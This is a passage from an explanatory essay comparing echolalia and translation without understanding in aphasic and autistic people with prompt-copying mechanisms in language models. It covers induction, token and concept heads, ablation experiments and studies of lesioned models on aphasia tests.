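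The patient who echoed "What time is it?" as "Quelle heure est-il?" may have recalled the whole French phrase, much as Geschwind's patient completed familiar sayings. People who learn French often memorise the two questions as equivalents. Her translation may therefore have required no more understanding than an ordinary echo, even though the French words were not in the question.

An unfamiliar sentence would be a better test, since the speaker could not have memorised its translation. Perecman (1984) described a patient, H.B., who spoke German, French and English and had damage to both temporal lobes. H.B. would say something in German, such as "aber nur ein bisschen", and then repeat it in English ("but only a little"). These were H.B.'s own remarks, however, and people may well understand what they have just said. H.B. was much worse at translating on request and, when asked to translate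 "Seife" ("soap"), replied "Französische Auskunft" ("French information").

Automatic translation can also occur in people whose comprehension is intact. *Paradoxical recovery in a bilingual patient with aphasia after right capsuloputaminal infarction* (2007) describes a native Galician speaker who also spoke Spanish. After a stroke deep in the right hemisphere, she was fluent in Spanish but not in Galician, had difficulty repeating Galician and automatically translated into Spanish. She understood both languages. Such translations may therefore reflect trouble controlling which language to use, and we cannot tell from them whether the speaker has understood.

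To show translation without comprehension, researchers need to test both abilities with the same words. Paradis, Goldblum and Abidi (1982) did this with a French-speaking Canadian who had had surgery on the left side of his brain. On one day he correctly translated "plafond", "porte" and "fenêtre" into English but could not identify the ceiling, door or window in the room. De Vreese, Motta and Toschi (1988) described a person with Alzheimer's disease who correctly translated the Italian names of objects into French but often could not point to the matching pictures.

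These cases are suggestive, but there are very few. Veyrac's evidence is the weakest, because a person who understands a command may still fail to carry it out. The Canadian patient's abilities changed from day to day, and in another test he understood every sentence, including those he could not translate. The person with Alzheimer's disease sometimes pointed to the right picture, and so may have retained part of the meaning of some words.

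All three cases of translation without comprehension involve single words or stock phrases, which a bilingual person could have learned in pairs. They make it plausible that someone can go directly from "porte" to "door" without thinking of a door, but they do not show that anyone can translate an unfamiliar sentence without understanding it. Translating an unfamiliar sentence would also require choosing between possible meanings and rearranging the words to fit another grammar.

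## Echolalia, and when an echo is used to communicate

People with echolalia repeat speech without being asked to. Some cannot stop themselves, while others echo to gain time, to agree or to ask for something. Someone who repeats "want a drink?" to get a drink gives more evidence of understanding than someone who repeats whatever they hear.

### Types of echolalia in aphasia

In 2017, Berthier and colleagues described five types of echolalia in aphasia, ranging from severe to mild. The table gives an example of each. The examples of ambient and effortful echolalia are made up, and the others come from Berthier and colleagues' 2021 report on two patients.

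| Type | What the person does | Someone says | The person says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient | Echoes speech meant for other people | "Did you sleep well?" (to another patient) | "Did you sleep well?" |
| Echoing approval | Says yes or no automatically, even if it contradicts the rest of the reply | "Are you tired?" | "Yes, I'm not tired!" |
| Automatic | Repeats exactly what someone says to them | "The child paints a flower." | "The child paints a flower." |
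| Mitigated | Changes the wording or intonation | "My cousin eats apples." | "Apple, your cousin eats apples." |
| Effortful | Repeats fragments slowly and with slurred speech | "Did your daughter visit yesterday?" | "Daughter… visit…" |

The 2017 article uses "echoing approval" for echoes of speech meant for other people, while the 2021 report uses it for self-contradictory answers like the one in the table.

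Ambient and automatic echolalia occur mainly in transcortical aphasias, in which people repeat well. Mitigated and effortful echolalia also occur in people who repeat poorly, such as those with conduction aphasia. A mitigated echo can help a person go over what they have heard, plan a reply, contradict the speaker or show sympathy. Many researchers have seen mitigated echoes as attempts to understand the words. Berthier and colleagues agree that they often are, but add that poor verbal memory and weak self-control can also produce them.

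The changes in a mitigated echo can be informative. The patient who turned "my cousin" into "your cousin" had kept track of whose cousin it was, or at least had a habit of switching pronouns when repeating someone else. An exact echo would not have been evidence of either.

### Why some people cannot stop echoing

Hearing speech seems to prepare the brain to repeat it. Berthier and colleagues proposed in 2017 that a network in both hemispheres, including parts of the frontal and parietal lobes and the basal ganglia, acts as a "brake" on this tendency. If brain damage weakens the brake, the person echoes without meaning to.

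The two patients in the 2021 report fit this account. They were a man of 71 and a woman of 73 with progressive supranuclear palsy, a degenerative disease that affects movement, balance and eye control. Both said little unprompted but repeated and understood speech well. During a standard aphasia test, the man produced 19 mitigated echoes, 16 automatic echoes and one echoing approval. The woman produced 54 mitigated echoes, three automatic echoes and one echoing approval. Neither produced any ambient echoes. Both were aware of their echoing and told the researchers, "I can't stop repeating what you say."

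The researchers tested their self-control with incomplete sentences. When asked to add a word that fitted, as "toothbrush" fits "He cleaned his teeth with a…", the man got 13 out of 15 right and the woman got all 15. Both scored zero when asked for a word that did not fit. The man did much better when he could read out a number from a sheet instead of thinking of a word (14 out of 15), but this hardly helped the woman (1 out of 15).

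They also had trouble understanding hints, scoring 3 and 5 on a test where healthy people average 18. So they understood most words and commands but often missed what a speaker intended. That could make it harder for them to tell when a remark calls for a reply rather than a repetition.

Two patients are too few to establish that failing to suppress a word and failing to suppress an echo have the same cause, but other evidence also suggests that they do. Berthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which magnetic stimulation of the supplementary motor area, near the top of the frontal lobes, induced automatic imitation in healthy volunteers.

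*Echolalia in patients with primary progressive aphasia* (2020) reports on a larger group, 45 patients with this degenerative condition, in which language deteriorates first. The researchers listened for echoes in ordinary conversation and heard them in 14 patients, and all the echoes were mitigated. Twelve of the 14 patients had the non-fluent form, in which speech becomes halting and ungrammatical.

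These 12 patients understood speech less well than the seven non-fluent patients who did not echo, but did equally well on repetition tests. They also imitated other people's behaviour more often and had less blood flow in areas on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, next to the region that the magnetic stimulation targeted. Poor comprehension and weak inhibition therefore occurred together, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much each contributed to the echoing.

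Poor comprehension alone does not seem to be enough to cause echolalia. Five of the 45 patients had the semantic form, in which people lose the meanings of words, and none of them echoed. But five is a small number, and Berthier and colleagues describe echolalia as very frequent in semantic dementia.

### Echoes in autistic children

Autistic children may echo speech immediately or after a delay of minutes, days or even years. Estimates of how many do so range from 25 to 91 percent, according to a review cited in *A novel method for examining autistic children's comprehension of individual words* (Mathée-Scott, Corrigan and colleagues, 2025).

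Until around 1980, most researchers thought that a child who echoed had not understood the words and was not trying to communicate. Barry Prizant and Judith Duchan tested this view in 1981 by analysing video recordings of four autistic children. The recordings contained 1,009 immediate echoes, which they sorted by what the child was doing at the time. *Language Acquisition and Communicative Behavior in Autism* (Prizant, 1983) lists the seven functions they found. The examples below are made up.

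| Function | Example |
|---|---|
| Taking a turn | Asked "What did you do today?", a child says "do today" and waits for the adult to go on |
| Naming something | Told "That's a bus", a child points to it and says "That's a bus" |
| Saying yes | Asked "Want some juice?", a child says "Want some juice" and takes the cup |
| Requesting | Asked "Shall I open the door?", a child says "Open the door" and pulls the adult towards it |
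| Rehearsing | Told "Put the ball in the box", a child murmurs "ball in the box" and then does it |
| Guiding one's own actions | Told "Walk slowly", a child repeats "walk slowly" while slowing down |
| No apparent purpose | A frightened child repeats "sit down" over and over to nobody |

Prizant concluded that children often echoed with a clear intention to communicate, but that doesn't mean they understood the words. *Gestalt Language and Gestalt Processing in Autism* points out that a child can take a turn by repeating a question they have not understood. The researchers counted an echo as rehearsal only if the child then said or did something that showed comprehension. When the child puts the ball in the box, the evidence that they understood the instruction is that action rather than the echo.

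The classification also depends on observers' judgements about what a child intended. What observers expect of echoes may lead them to see a purpose in a chance gesture or to miss a real request.

Autistic children's echoes can also show knowledge of grammar. Buium and Stuecher (1974), in *On some language parameters of autistic echolalia*, studied how an autistic child repeated sentences and concluded that he recognised some of the grammatical relations in them. Although the study covered only one child, its finding resembles the grammatical corrections that some adults with brain damage make when they repeat faulty sentences.

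Roberts (1989), in *Echolalia and Comprehension in Autistic Children*, tested how well ten autistic children, aged 4 to 17, understood language, and separately recorded about 100 utterances from most of them. Children who understood less echoed more (a correlation of −0.74), and those who understood more altered, or "mitigated", a larger share of their echoes (a correlation of 0.75). The most common change, found in 44 of the 56 mitigated echoes that Roberts classified, was to add a "yes", a "no" or a short remark, as in "Do you want a drink, yes please."

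These correlations are strong but leave nearly half the variation between children unexplained, so the amount a child echoes is a poor guide to how much that child understands. The sample was also small, and Roberts did not control for IQ or the speech therapy some of the children had received.

All the children Roberts studied echoed, whereas the patients with primary progressive aphasia who produced mitigated echoes were compared with people who did not echo. Her results therefore need not conflict with the finding that those patients had poorer comprehension. A mitigated echo may suggest more understanding than an exact one but less than an ordinary answer.

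### Delayed phrases with a settled meaning

One autistic youth used to greet people by asking, "Are you a good witch or a bad witch?" The example comes from a 2025 article, *How do we reconcile the seemingly contradictory theories of Gestalt language processing*. Glinda asks Dorothy this question when they first meet in the film *The Wizard of Oz*, so someone who connects the line with that moment could reasonably use it as a greeting. Listeners who do not know the connection hear a strange question, while family members and teachers may know exactly what it means.

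Prizant described a young woman who came up to him with a gauze pad taped to her arm. She touched the pad and told him that the doctor had looked at "your pain" yesterday, then added "blood", "needle" and "Don't worry, this won't hurt you." She was telling him about her own blood test in words she had apparently heard during it, which is why she called her own pain "your pain". Similarly, a child may ask for a biscuit by saying "Do you want a biscuit?", because adults say that just before giving one.

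In these cases, the phrase gets its meaning from the situation in which the speaker first heard it, and the speaker need not work it out from the separate words. The youth's greeting shows that he knows when to use the phrase, but he could use it correctly every time whether or not he knows what a witch is. Finding out whether he understands "witch" would take a different test.

Prizant and Patrick Rydell later analysed almost 400 delayed echoes from three autistic children and identified 14 functions, including protesting, calling for attention and giving new information. These children differed from one another much more than the children in the study of immediate echoes did. This makes sense if each child's phrases depend on what that child has heard and when.

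### The dispute over gestalt language processing

In 1983, Prizant suggested that many autistic children begin with memorised phrases, which they use as single units with little knowledge of the words in them. Some of these children later break the phrases into parts and recombine them. He called this a gestalt style and contrasted it with an analytic style, in which children start with single words and learn to combine them. Ann Peters had described both styles in children without autism and thought that many children mix them. Prizant presented his ideas as "working arguments" that needed more research.

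Marge Blanc, an American speech therapist, developed the idea into a six-stage programme called Natural Language Acquisition. StatPearls (2024), an online reference for clinicians, gives examples of the stages. A child begins with whole phrases such as "Let's get out of here", then alters them ("Want out of here"), isolates single words and pairs them ("Want out"), and builds a first simple sentence ("I get out"). More complex sentences follow, such as "I want to get out" and "How long do you want to play outside?" In the programme, therapists are supposed to speak to children differently at each stage.

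*Using the Natural Language Acquisition Protocol to Support Gestalt Language Development* (Blanc, 2023) describes gestalt development as a distinct and natural way of acquiring language. The evidence for this includes 15 years of records from Blanc's clinic, with speech samples from dozens of people. Supporters also note that the idea fits usage-based theories of language, in which all children work out grammar from phrases they have heard.

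Critics reply that nobody has properly tested the programme. Bryant, Bowen and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Review of Interventions Based on Gestalt Language Processing*, searched 18 databases and three clinical trial registries for experiments on therapies of this kind and found none that qualified. This lack of evidence does not show that the therapy fails. Hutchins, Knox and Fletcher (2024), in *Natural language acquisition and gestalt language processing*, also object to the theory, arguing that the term "gestalt language processor" is poorly defined and that the proposed stages are implausible.

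Lorang, Mathée-Scott and colleagues (2025) challenge the theory most directly in *A Response to Blanc and Colleagues' Viewpoint on Gestalt Language Processing*. They argue that the theory bases its account of how children process speech on what children say, although speaking and understanding are separate abilities. They also cite eye-tracking studies of more than 300 autistic children aged 3 to 17. When children saw a bike and a cookie and heard "eat the cookie", they tended to look at the cookie as soon as they heard "eat". They could not have done this if they took in the sentence only as a whole.

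These results are strong evidence against the idea that autistic children in general hear sentences as unanalysed chunks. However, the results are averages, and an experimenter chose the sentences. A child might process those sentences word by word and still not know the words in a favourite line from a cartoon.

Mathée-Scott and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Lorang's, designed an experiment to test this. They picked out delayed echoes from recordings of two autistic children, aged 3 and 4, and checked them with the parents. One child often said "Jump like a froggy", a line from a children's video. The researchers showed her a frog and a dog side by side, said "Find the froggy" and measured where she looked. They did the same with other words from each child's echoes, saying them in two kinds of phrase and on their own.

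If the children had not known the words, they would have looked at the right picture about half the time. Depending on how the researchers presented the word, the girl looked at it 68 to 74 percent of the time and the boy 67 to 86 percent. The girl therefore understood words in her echoes, even though she had scored only 50 on a standard comprehension test on which the average is 100.

Two children are too few to settle the dispute. The experiment also cannot show whether they understood "froggy" when they first began to repeat the line, which is the stage the gestalt theory is mainly about. But it shows that a child can echo a whole phrase and know words in it, so therapists cannot infer from the echo alone that a child doesn't know any of the words.

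It is also unclear how the theory fits with other research on autism. Psychologists have long described autistic people as unusually attentive to detail, but according to the gestalt theory they take in language as wholes. Exact echoes fit either account, since a child might reproduce a line perfectly because they treat it as one unit or because they notice every sound in it.

### The objection to "meaningless repetition"

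The StatPearls entry on echolalia still opens by defining it as "meaningless repetition", though it later lists requesting, agreeing and other uses. This view has a long history. McFayden and colleagues write that behaviourists classified echolalia as self-stimulation, and Prizant, in *Echolalia Articles*, recalls that therapists used to think they should discourage or eliminate it before teaching language.

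Many autistic people and researchers object that this misdescribes autistic speakers. If a therapist trains the young woman with the gauze pad to stop echoing, she may lose her only way of telling people about the needle. Mathée-Scott and colleagues note that echolalia has also become part of how some autistic people see themselves. Both sides of the gestalt dispute regard echolalia as a form of communication. Lorang and colleagues, who criticize the gestalt theory, argue that it makes a mistake similar to the older view's, because it assumes without testing that children do not understand the words they echo.

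Berthier and colleagues take a more mixed view of echolalia in aphasia. They think therapists should try to reduce echoes that disrupt conversation, but that it may be better to build on the echoes when a person has no other speech. The choice depends on what the echoes do for the person, and some do nothing useful.

An echo therefore does not show whether the speaker understands the words. Similarly, showing that a language model has copied or recited a passage removes one reason to think it can use the passage's meaning, but does not establish that it can't.

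## Copying from the prompt, and what damage to a model does to it

A language model can copy text from its prompt without using the text's meaning, and researchers understand one mechanism for this in some detail. They have also found a second mechanism, which carries over whole words rather than single tokens. By switching off each mechanism in turn, they can test whether copying and the use of meaning can be damaged separately in a model, as they can in some patients.

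### Induction heads

A language model has a series of layers, each containing attention heads, and heads in later layers can use information from earlier ones. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more probable. Elhage and colleagues first identified one in 2021 in a toy model with two layers, according to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025).

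Suppose a prompt mentions a waxwing, which is a kind of bird, and later ends with the letter "w". The model reads "waxwing" as three tokens, "w", "ax" and "wing". It can complete the word in four steps:

1. In an early layer, a head at each token looks back one place and adds information about the token it finds there. This marks the earlier "ax" as coming after "w".
2. In a later layer, an induction head at the final "w" searches for a token marked as coming after "w", and puts most of its weight on "ax".
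3. The head passes along the information that this token is "ax", which makes "ax" more probable as the next token.
4. The software adds "ax" to the text and runs the model again. The same heads now find the token marked as coming after "ax", which is "wing".

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that this takes two layers because "ax" and the later "w" share no information at first. The early head has to link them. None of the steps depends on what a waxwing is, so the mechanism also works on random tokens, much as a person can repeat "blorf".

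Small models rely heavily on induction heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested three models on artificial sequences of tokens with all their induction heads switched off. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted the next token no better than chance. The 3-billion-parameter model still beat chance but did far worse than before. Switching off the same number of other, randomly chosen heads made little difference.

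### Token heads and concept heads

Copying one token at a time does not explain how a model translates a word from its prompt, because the translation may have a different number of tokens. For example, "potatoes" may be two tokens and its French translation four. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for heads that copy a whole word or name at once. They call these concept induction heads, and call the ordinary kind token induction heads.

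Token heads and concept heads attend to different parts of a word. When a model is about to copy "windowpane", which its tokenizer splits into "window", "p" and "ane", its token heads attend to "window", the next token to output. Its concept heads attend to "ane", the last token, which is where earlier research had found that models tend to store information about a whole word.

To find the concept heads, Feucht and colleagues gave every head in a model a score. With "waxwing" as the example, the procedure is:

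1. Write a prompt consisting of random tokens, "waxwing", a line break, the same random tokens again, and "w".
2. Write a second prompt in which different random tokens replace everything before the line break, so there is no "waxwing" to copy.
3. Run the model on the first prompt and record one head's output at the last random token before the final "w".
4. Run the model on the second prompt, insert that output at the same place, and measure how much more probable "ax" becomes as the token after "w".

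A head that carried only the next token would help the model predict "w", which the prompt already supplies. If the head makes "ax" more probable, it has probably carried more of the word. The score is the average over 1,024 names and phrases, such as "Paul Chambers":

concept score = average of [P(second token, with the head's output inserted) − P(second token, without it)]

For the token score, the researchers replaced "waxwing" with random tokens and measured the probability of the first one:

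token score = average of [P(first random token, with the head's output inserted) − P(first random token, without it)]

A single head has a tiny effect. The highest concept score in Llama-2-7b was 0.0011, about a tenth of a percentage point and roughly ten times the next highest. The scores are therefore useful mainly for ranking heads.

Feucht and colleagues also checked whether the concept heads copy any run of tokens, meaningful or not. They measured how much each head raised the probability of the second token in a random sequence, and the largest effects were at most a third as large as those for real names and phrases. However, a high concept score does not show that a head carries meaning, because a head could help predict the rest of a word by carrying only its spelling.

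They scored the heads of Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b, which are small models by current standards, with about 7 or 8 billion parameters each. Few heads ranked near the top on both scores, and across the heads in each model the two scores were unrelated or negatively related. The division is not perfect, since the head with the third-highest token score in Llama-2-7b also attended considerably to the ends of words. In OLMo-2-7b, some of the top concept heads had high token scores earlier in training, so concept heads may develop out of token heads.

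### Switching off each kind of head

Feucht and colleagues then tested what each kind of head does. Their prompts listed ten words and began a second list that gave the answers for the first nine, and the model had to supply the tenth. Depending on the task, the answers were English translations, synonyms, antonyms, the same words in capitals, or exact copies. Another task used random tokens instead of words. The researchers ran 1,024 prompts per task and checked only the first token of the model's answer.

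To switch off a head, they replaced its output with its average output on ordinary documents. They switched off the highest-scoring heads first, then gradually more. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7b.

| Task | Without concept heads | Without token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copy random tokens | Little change | Fails |
| Copy English words | Little change | Little change |
| Put English words in capitals | Little change | Little change |
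| Translate into English | Much worse | Little change |
| Give a synonym or an antonym | Much worse | Little change |

This is a double dissociation, although part of it follows from how the researchers chose the heads. They picked token heads for their ability to copy random tokens, so the model should fail at that task without them. Its ability to still translate is more informative. The effect of removing the concept heads is also informative, because the researchers had not used translation, synonyms or antonyms to choose them.

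The model copied English words well after either kind of damage, so a correct copy of ordinary English does not show which heads produced it. Similarly, a correct repetition does not show which of Coslett and colleagues' two subtypes of transcortical sensory aphasia a patient has.

A further experiment suggests that concept heads carry information that doesn't depend on any one language. Feucht and colleagues took the output of these heads while Llama-2-7b was translating the word for "child" from Spanish into Italian. They inserted it while the model was translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese, and the model produced the Chinese word for "child". This worked best when they transferred the output of about 80 heads. Transferring the output of another group, called function vector heads, could change the language of the answer without changing its meaning. Translation requires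 both groups. They overlap somewhat, and in both Llama models the same head ranked first in each group.

### Paraphrasing instead of copying

The researchers also asked damaged models to copy whole sentences. One, from Vladimir Nabokov's novel *Pale Fire*, begins "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines". The narrator adds that he has often caught himself borrowing "a kind of opalescent light from my poet's fiery orb". The intact Llama-2-7b copied the sentence exactly. After the researchers switched off the 32 of its 1,024 heads with the highest token scores, it began "I have reread my comments on his lines" and continued "I have caught myself many times borrowing from his fiery orb". This version kept most of the meaning but left out details such as "not without pleasure".

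Other models kept less of it. OLMo-2-7b wrote that the narrator had reread the poet's lines, when he had reread his own comments on them. Pythia-6.9b added that he had found the comments "in general, true", which is not in the original. When the researchers asked the four models to copy a short computer program, only Llama-3-8b wrote one that did the same thing, and its code was different from the original.

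These are single examples, and the researchers did not measure how often the damaged models preserved a sentence's meaning. They chose to switch off 32 heads because that number produced paraphrases without stopping the models from copying altogether. Without those heads, OLMo-2-7b did well at copying a list of ten English words when the prompt supplied the first nine, but it could not reproduce any of the list when it had to write out all ten.

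The separation between the two kinds of head is clearest in the Llama models. In Pythia-6.9b, switching off token heads also harmed translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for this, but they note that Pythia's developers trained it on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the others, so its two kinds of copying may not have fully separated. In OLMo-2-7b, switching off concept heads also impaired the copying of random tokens. Even in Llama-2-7b, the separation was weaker for single-token words.

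Two later papers fit the account without testing it directly. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) examined the induction heads that Feucht and colleagues had identified in Llama-2-7b, and found that they responded most strongly when a phrase was repeated in the same wording. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) looked for the heads whose attention best predicted the next token in novels. The best 40 all did so by copying what had followed the current token in the passage they attended to. Token heads should behave this way, but the evidence comes from observing the model rather than from ablation.

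### How far the comparison with aphasia goes

Feucht and colleagues compare models without token heads to people with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder caused by brain damage. In 1966, Marshall and Newcombe described a patient who read "canary" aloud as "parrot" and "college" as "school". He could access the meanings of written words but could not turn their letters into sounds.

Aphasia is an even closer comparison, since the models were copying rather than reading aloud. Without concept heads, Llama-2-7b could copy words but not translate them or find synonyms, which resembles transcortical sensory aphasia. Without token heads, it kept much of a sentence's meaning but lost the exact wording, like Geschwind's patient with conduction aphasia who repeated "three-quarters" as "seventy-five". People with conduction aphasia also have trouble with invented words, and the model without token heads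 could not copy random tokens.

The comparison with conduction aphasia is weaker in one respect. Some of Geschwind's patients could not repeat even simple words, but Llama-2-7b still copied English words without its token heads, apparently because its concept heads were enough.

The comparison with transcortical sensory aphasia depends on how well the word-list tasks test comprehension. They include no commands to follow, questions to answer or objects to pick out. Translating single words is not a reliable test of comprehension, since the French-speaking Canadian patient could translate "porte" when he could not identify a door. Synonym and antonym tasks depend more directly on meaning, although a model could learn pairs such as "hot" and "cold" from seeing them together.

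The results therefore show that a model can copy words after losing some abilities that normally draw on their meaning. They do not show that a model without concept heads understands nothing, or that an intact model uses only its token heads when it copies a sentence.

### A test of aphasia for language models

Other researchers have tried to imitate aphasia by damaging models, then scored them on clinical tests. Standard tests include tasks that a text-only model cannot do, such as pointing to a picture or touching one's nose. *The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB)* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2025) adapts an existing clinical test for text-only models, with four parts of five items each.

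| Part | Example | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Connected text | "Tell me about your first job." | Presence or absence of 19 features of aphasia |
| Word comprehension | Choose which of six things is "an animal with a mane" | Right or wrong |
| Sentence comprehension | "Do you cut the grass with an axe?" | Right or wrong |
| Repetition | "The sun rises in the East" | Exact match |

The repetition items range from "house" to a sentence about an ambitious journalist. Roll and colleagues point out that repetition tests different things in people and models. A person has to hear the words and keep their sounds in memory. For a model, the task tests whether the model can keep its attention on the source text and avoid paraphrasing or elaborating.

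All five word comprehension questions list the correct answer first, so a model that copied the first option would get full marks. A model that repeated the whole question would also get full marks if the scorer gives credit for the first option named. In a bedside test, by contrast, a patient who only repeats "touch your nose" gets no credit. The sentence questions are harder to pass by copying because they do not contain the word "yes" or "no", although a model that answered "yes" every time would get three out of five.

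Scoring the connected text requires judgement. Roll and colleagues had speech therapists mark 561 texts by patients and damaged models, and more than one therapist marked 82 of them. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.286 between therapists and 0.255 between the therapists' majority verdict and an automatic scorer, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The automatic scorer agreed with the therapists about as well as they agreed with one another, but agreement was low in both cases, so counts of particular symptoms are rough.

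### Symptoms in damaged models and in patients

In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) used the battery to compare damaged models with patients. In five models with about a billion parameters each, they set between a quarter and all of the numbers in one component of one layer to zero. The components belonged either to the attention heads or to the feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. They compared the 112,426 resulting outputs with 6,000 speech samples from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings and transcripts.

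Every symptom they looked for appeared in some damaged model, but the overall pattern was mostly unlike that of patients.

| Symptom | Damaged models | AphasiaBank speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Getting stuck in a repetition loop | 43.4% | 10.9% |
| Going off topic | 39.4% | 31.6% |
| Unclear meaning | 14.4% | 45.2% |
| Trouble finding words | 0.3% | 22.2% |
| Empty speech | 0.2% | 14.1% |

The repetition loops are not echolalia, because the model repeats its own words rather than someone else's. One damaged model, for example, described a scene by writing "The boy is pushing the girl" over and over. The researchers generated the text by always taking the most probable token, which also contributed to the loops because it tends to produce them even in undamaged models.

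Symptoms also combined differently in the models than in people. In a smaller set of texts that speech therapists had marked, 50 of 306 human samples fitted a rule for recognising a classical type of aphasia, while none of the 255 samples from damaged models did. Some types of damage produced symptoms closer to one type of human aphasia than to another, but Roll and colleagues conclude that the differences far outweigh the similarities. They suggest that the types of aphasia reflect how the human brain learns and processes language, rather than how any damaged language system behaves.

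Most of this evidence comes from very small models. In a model with 7 billion parameters, damaging a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, so the researchers had to damage several layers at once. Larger models may therefore need a different kind of damage before anyone can compare them with patients.

### Damage that harms repetition and comprehension together

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) started from the symptoms and searched for damage that would cause them. The researchers trained a classifier to tell apart healthy speech, several types of aphasia and the garbled text that broken models often produce. They asked 11 models to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Then they switched off attention heads one after another until the classifier judged the answer aphasic, and restored any heads that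 didn't need to be off to get that result.

They succeeded in 54 of 66 attempts. With 101 heads switched off, Llama-2-13B-chat told the story as "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me", though it still said it knew the story. But the damage had impaired the models' language generally, and the imitation did not extend to other tasks. When the researchers gave new prompts to models they had damaged to resemble Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia, only 1 of 184 answers fitted the intended type.

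They also gave the damaged models the short-answer parts of the Text Aphasia Battery. The median score was 4 out of 15, compared with 8.5 before the damage. The table shows the average number of items lost in each part, out of five.

| Models | Repetition | Word comprehension | Sentence comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (four models) | 4.0 | 2.06 | 2.75 |
| GPT-2, Llama-2 and Pythia (seven models) | 0.50 | 1.47 | 1.37 |

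The older models seem to fit the pattern of transcortical aphasia, since damage reduced their comprehension more than their repetition. However, some of them scored low on repetition even before the damage. The intact Llama-2 models scored zero because the test required an exact match and they added extra words. When asked to repeat "breakfast", one replied "Sure! Breakfast." A human examiner would probably accept that answer.

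The Qwen3.5 models provide a better test, because they repeated all five items perfectly before the damage. Afterwards they repeated about one in five and got roughly three or four of the ten comprehension questions right, about as many as they would by guessing. The damage impaired their repetition, which transcortical aphasia spares.

This does not mean that repetition and comprehension always fail together in models, because the researchers searched for heads that would make a story sound aphasic, not for heads that would impair one ability but not the other. Feucht and colleagues chose heads by what they copied and found a much clearer separation, although in older models and with simpler tasks.

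Software settings can also make a model seem to have trouble repeating text. To prevent loops in the stories, the researchers used a setting that makes a model less likely to produce any token that has already appeared. They turned it off for the repetition test because it would have discouraged the words the model had to repeat.

A second method in the same study gave more lasting results. The researchers recorded the models' internal activity while the models read transcripts of patients and of healthy speakers, then added the average difference between the two to the activity of undamaged models as those models wrote. On new prompts, at least one of two experts recognised the intended type of aphasia in 44 of 76 answers meant to show Broca's and 44 of 77 meant to show Wernicke's. But this may show only that a model can imitate how patients talk, which it could do without losing any comprehension.

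### More favourable results

Two other groups report closer matches with patients. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, trained two models on the speech of people with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia and noted which components contributed most to learning it. They then disabled up to 2 percent of the components in the original models and tested these models on a text version of the Western Aphasia Battery. Disabling the components linked to aphasia lowered the scores more than disabling the same number at random.

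The researchers tested repetition and comprehension but combined them with speech and naming into a single score. A fall in that score could come from any of the four, so it cannot show whether a model kept its ability to repeat while losing comprehension. Even the intact models scored about 94 to 95 out of 100, just above the 93.8 cut-off for aphasia.

In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the parameters of a model that can process images, then had it name pictures from a test that 278 patients had taken. They sorted the answers into seven categories, including correct answers, words with a related meaning and invented words. For 97.8 percent of patients, they found a form of damage that brought the model's totals close to the patient's in at least six categories.

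They tried 4,000 settings and repeated each 50 times with different random noise, so they had many chances to find a match. In a stricter comparison, they drew only five settings at random for each patient, and 34.9 percent of patients had a match in at least six categories, compared with 25.8 percent for artificial profiles that mixed the category totals independently. Errors therefore do combine in the damaged model somewhat as they do in patients, but the resemblance is much weaker than the main result suggests.

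In November 2026, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues asked in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* whether the same pictures were difficult for the model and for 88 patients. They predicted that errors of meaning would match but errors of sound would not, because the model works with written tokens and has no process for assembling speech sounds. Correlations were moderate in six of eight error categories, from about 0.32 to 0.50. They were lower for real words that sound like the target, such as "mat" for "cat" (about 0.11), and for invented words that do not resemble it (about 0.08).

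Repetition requires a patient, but not a model, to hold sounds in memory. Damage that causes similar naming errors in both may therefore affect their repetition differently.

### Which patients the studies included

Whether these studies bear on repetition without comprehension also depends on the patients they used.

| Study | Types of aphasia | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Roll and colleagues, 2026 | Anomic, Broca's, conduction, transcortical motor, Wernicke's | Symptoms in text |
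| *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* | Anomic, Broca's, conduction, Wernicke's | Stories and instructions |
| Wang and colleagues | Broca's, Wernicke's | Speech samples, then a combined test score |
| Yang and colleagues, November 2026 | Anomic, Broca's, conduction, global, transcortical, Wernicke's | Picture naming |

The earlier picture-naming study matched each patient individually rather than by type. The November study lists "transcortical" as a single group, and picture naming cannot show whether those patients could repeat what they did not understand. The transcortical motor patients in the comparison by Roll and colleagues understand speech fairly well, so they are not a substitute for people with the sensory or mixed form.

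People with transcortical sensory aphasia differ from people with Wernicke's aphasia only in their ability to repeat speech. A classifier given only retellings of Cinderella has no access to that difference, so adding stories from people with transcortical sensory aphasia would not be enough for it to tell the two groups apart. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* merged conduction and anomic aphasia into one class because separating them also requires a repetition test.

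## Reciting text from training

Copying heads can only reproduce text that is in the prompt, so researchers test recitation by giving the model the beginning of a known text and withholding the rest.

### Fifty tokens in, fifty tokens out

In the standard test, researchers take a passage of 100 tokens from the training data and give the model the first 50. The software then generates 50 more, choosing the most probable token each time. If the result matches the rest of the passage exactly, the passage counts as recited. Researchers mostly use models without chat training, because such models simply continue the text they receive.

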